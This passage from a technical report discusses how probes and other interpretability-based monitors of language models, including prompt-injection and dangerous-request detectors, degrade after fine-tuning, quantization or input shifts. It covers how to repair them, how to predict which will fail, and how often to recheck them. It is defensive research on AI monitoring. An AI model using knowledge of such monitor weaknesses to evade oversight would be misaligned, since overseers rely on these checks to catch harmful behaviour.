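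Realignment is more useful when the training data are private, deleted or owned by another company. It also saves work when many probes share a layer, since one map works for all of them. However, it needs activations from the old model, which may be unavailable after the update, so a cautious developer would save them for a varied set of texts beforehand. When Alpman and Altun replaced their 600 sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages, a realigned mean-shift probe for prompt injections improved from 0.78 to 0.89 AUROC on a new dataset.

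Neither repair corrects the threshold. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of one set of benign prompts, then applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest. It flagged 31% of them with realigned probes and 27% with probes trained on the new model. When they set the threshold on some of the safe XSTest prompts instead, it flagged about 5% of the rest, as intended. The realigned mean-shift probe then caught 81% of unsafe prompts and a new one caught 86%, but a realigned logistic probe caught only 51%. Duan's probes were logistic, so their recovery in AUROC may not extend to recall at a strict threshold.

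Realignment doesn't repair input shift either. On documents of about 4,000 tokens, much longer than the training prompts, Alpman and Altun's realigned probes scored between 0.72 and 0.76. Probes trained on the new model with the same short prompts scored 0.77, so the realignment map was not the main problem. Before choosing a repair, the developer has to find out what changed. Decker and colleagues point out that retraining may be unavoidable if the relationship between inputs and labels has changed, but is useless if a sensor has broken. For a probe, the equivalent of a broken sensor might be a changed prompt template, which the developer could reverse.

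There is less evidence on repairing other tools. A developer could translate activations before passing them to a sparse dictionary. But a dictionary has to reconstruct the whole activation, so a map that captures 41% of the variance may be good enough for a probe but useless for a dictionary. For dictionaries, the better-tested repairs are fine-tuning and, for new kinds of text, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer.

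### Predicting which probes will fail

A company with many monitors may not be able to test them all at once, so Duan also trained a predictor to rank them by risk. Its inputs are all available before anyone tests the updated model:

- the model, monitor, layer and type of update
- the probe's accuracy, calibration and recall on the original model
- how far that accuracy was above the minimum Duan required
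- geometric measures, such as the distance between the class averages and the length of the probe's weight vector

A predictor like this can appear accurate just by learning that fine-tuning causes larger losses than quantization. Duan therefore compared it with lookup tables, which predict the average loss in similar past cases. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses when Duan left one group of cases out of training.

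| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan required an advantage of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and the predictor reached it in three. It did worst on an unseen model, which is the situation developers face when they adopt a new model. The experiment included only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and predict for the other.

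The advantage of 0.136 on unseen families may be overstated. Duan counted separate and merged LoRA adapters as different families, although merging hardly changes the results, so when one was left out, the predictor could still learn from its near-copy. Duan also picked the best of several predictors and sets of inputs for each test, which slightly favors the predictor.

Even so, the ranking could save work. When 30% of the cases could be rechecked, using the ranking to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than the alternatives did. But with a rank correlation of 0.7, a failing probe can easily end up near the bottom of the list. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to check first and says it must not replace the checks. For probes that judge prompts, rerunning the old test set often takes so little compute that a developer can skip the ranking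 and check everything.

### Checking after events

The simplest schedule is to check a tool whenever the model or the kind of input it receives changes. A change to the model's weights is the clearest reason to check, and Duan recommends rechecking monitors by default after any fine-tuning, with quick spot checks after quantization. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probes caught most short attacks but almost no long ones, so a developer should test its probes on long inputs before raising the maximum input length. It should also check its tools before using the model in a new product or a new language, since Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature stopped working in French.

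A rough calculation shows when an immediate check is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the event breaks the tool, *L* the loss per day while nobody notices, *D* the number of days until someone would otherwise notice, and *C* the cost of a check. Checking immediately pays if

*pLD* > *C*.

Suppose a check costs $900, an undetected failure costs $400 a day, and the next routine check is 15 days away. In Duan's experiment, AUROC dropped substantially in about 43% of the LoRA fine-tuning cases and 2% of the quantization cases. If these shares are used as the probability of failure, the expected loss without an immediate check is 0.43 × 400 × 15, or $2,580, after fine-tuning and about $120 after quantization. A $900 check is therefore worth running only after fine-tuning. If the developer can reuse old labeled prompts and the check costs $50, it is worth running after either change.

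Checks prompted by known events miss unannounced changes, such as new uses and new attacks. A company that rents a model from another may not know when the provider updates it. Such changes call for regular checks or a drift alarm. An alarm should trigger a check, not an automatic repair. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, found that methods that retrain whenever they detect drift do so far too often when retraining is expensive.

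### How often to check

Factory managers also have to decide when to check machines whose failures show up only on inspection. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* defines the best schedule as the one that minimizes the sum of checking costs and expected losses from undetected failures.

A simple version assumes that a tool fails at random moments, λ times per day on average, and that every check finds the failure and leads to a repair. If checks are *T* days apart, they cost *C*/*T* per day. A failure is equally likely to occur at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days on average, as the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* explains. The average cost per day is therefore

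*C*/*T* + λ*LT*/2.

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −*C*/*T*² + λ*L*/2, to zero gives

*T* = √(2*C*/(λ*L*)).

Suppose again that a check costs $900 and an undetected failure costs $400 a day, and that the tool fails once every 200 days on average. Then λ is 0.005 and *T* is √(1,800/2), or 30 days. Checks cost an average of $30 a day, and undetected failures cost another $30. Checking every 15 or every 60 days would raise the total from $60 to $75 a day. Because *T* depends on the square root of λ, an estimate of λ that is four times too high or too low halves or doubles *T*, which raises the total cost by only 25%.

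The formula also works for a tool that deteriorates steadily, if every check ends in a repair and *C* includes the cost of that repair. If the daily loss grows by *g* dollars each day, it averages *gT*/2 between checks, so *g* replaces λ*L* in the formula. If *g* is $2, the best interval is again 30 days.

The rule breaks down when checks are very expensive. Leung (2008), in *An Alternative Approach for Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, uses an exact condition, which for free repairs is

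(1 + λ*T*)e<sup>−λ*T*</sup> = 1 − λ*C*/*L*.

For small λ*T*, the left side is about 1 − (λ*T*)²/2, which gives the square-root rule. In the example above, the exact interval is 31.6 days, close to the rule's 30. But in one of Leung's examples, a machine earns $1,000 a day, fails every 100 days on average and costs $90,000 to inspect. The square-root rule gives an interval of 134 days, while the best interval is 468 days.

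Checks can also miss failures. If each check independently has a chance *b* of missing a failure, the average undetected time rises from *T*/2 to *T*(1 + *b*)/(2(1 − *b*)), and the best interval becomes

*T* = √(2*C*(1 − *b*)/(λ*L*(1 + *b*))).

If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a decline (*b* = 0.2), the interval between checks shortens from 30 days to 24.5. Kaio and Osaki (1988) show in *Inspection policies* that when a check can miss a failure, the first interval should be longer than the later ones, because a tool that has passed a check may already have failed. In one of their examples, with a 10% chance of a miss, the first interval is 15.1 and the later ones are 13.4.

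Repeated checks of a monitor are probably not independent. A test set with no examples of a new kind of attack will miss the problem every time, so running it more often wastes money, and the developer has to add new cases instead.

### What nobody has measured

The formula's weak point is λ, because the studies discussed here provide no monthly failure rate for any interpretability tool. Duan and others have measured how often probes fail per update, but that rate can't simply replace a monthly one. If a developer fine-tunes its model once a month, failures from fine-tuning happen at known moments, and the best time to check is right after each fine-tuning run. So λ should include only failures that occur between updates.

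The loss *L* is also hard to estimate. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that some organizations can't quantify the loss from an outdated model because its effects are too diffuse or contested. A monitor for dangerous requests is one example. Its developer may do better to decide how long a failure could reasonably go unnoticed and use that as the interval between checks.

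Research on other machine-learning models doesn't provide a standard decay rate to use for these tools. Regol and colleagues treat the speed of decay as unknown and forecast it separately for each system, based on how past models performed on later data. They usually have only 10 to 20 models and datasets to work with, and they weigh the expected gain from retraining against its cost. Their method beat the alternatives on seven datasets. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) likewise warns that retraining on a fixed schedule can come too early or too late.

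A developer could apply the same idea to probes by recording the result of every check. After a few model versions, it could calculate how often its own probes fail. With many ordinary models, the developer eventually learns the right answer without running a check, as when a customer reports a fraudulent payment. Nobody reports an unfaithful explanation, so the developer has to run new ablations or collect new labels to build such a record.

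### Practice in regulated fields

Regulators mostly combine continuous monitoring with reviews after major changes. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to plan how they will collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The Act sets no general interval for checks. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a system that keeps learning after release does not need one for changes the provider specified in the original assessment.

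Providers have more time to prepare. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems has moved 16 months later, to December 2, 2027, and that other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provide more time.

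In the US, the maker of a medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. Under the Food and Drug Administration's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes to the device's AI, how the maker will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time.

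Neither system was designed for interpretability tools, but a plan written in advance would work well for them too. Before an update, a developer could list the permitted changes, the test for each monitor, the lowest acceptable recall and the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The developer would then find it harder to accept a weakened monitor just because the new model is ready to launch.

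The table lists a suggested trigger, check and first repair for each kind of tool. Entries marked E rest on at least one experiment or proof described in this report, often only one, and entries marked J are judgements.

| Tool | When to check | How to check | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that judges prompts | After fine-tuning (E) or a new kind of input (E), and at regular intervals (J) | Old labeled prompts after an update, new labels after an input shift, with the threshold unchanged (E) | Retrain on the old labels after an update (E), or add examples of the new inputs (E), then reset the threshold (E) |
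| Probe that judges the model's answers or behavior | Same events (E) | New labels for the updated model's answers (J) | Retrain on the new labels (E) |
| Sparse dictionary | After fine-tuning (E) or heavy quantization (E) | Compare feature strengths on the same texts (E), and intervene on the features in use (J) | Fine-tune the dictionary (E), then relabel its features (J) |
| Surrogate model | After any change to the model it imitates (J), or on inputs outside the data it was fitted to (E) | Compare its answers with the model's near the cases of interest (E) | Refit it to the current model and inputs (J) |
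| Amortized explainer | After any change to the explained model (J) or a new kind of input (E) | New ablations on a random sample (J) | Blend uncertain explanations with Monte Carlo estimates (E, familiar inputs only), or retrain after a model change (J) |
| Activation oracle | After fine-tuning of the target model (J) or for a new type of question (J) | Questions with known answers, compared with a model that sees only the text (E) | Try an oracle trained on the original model before training one on the changed model (E) |
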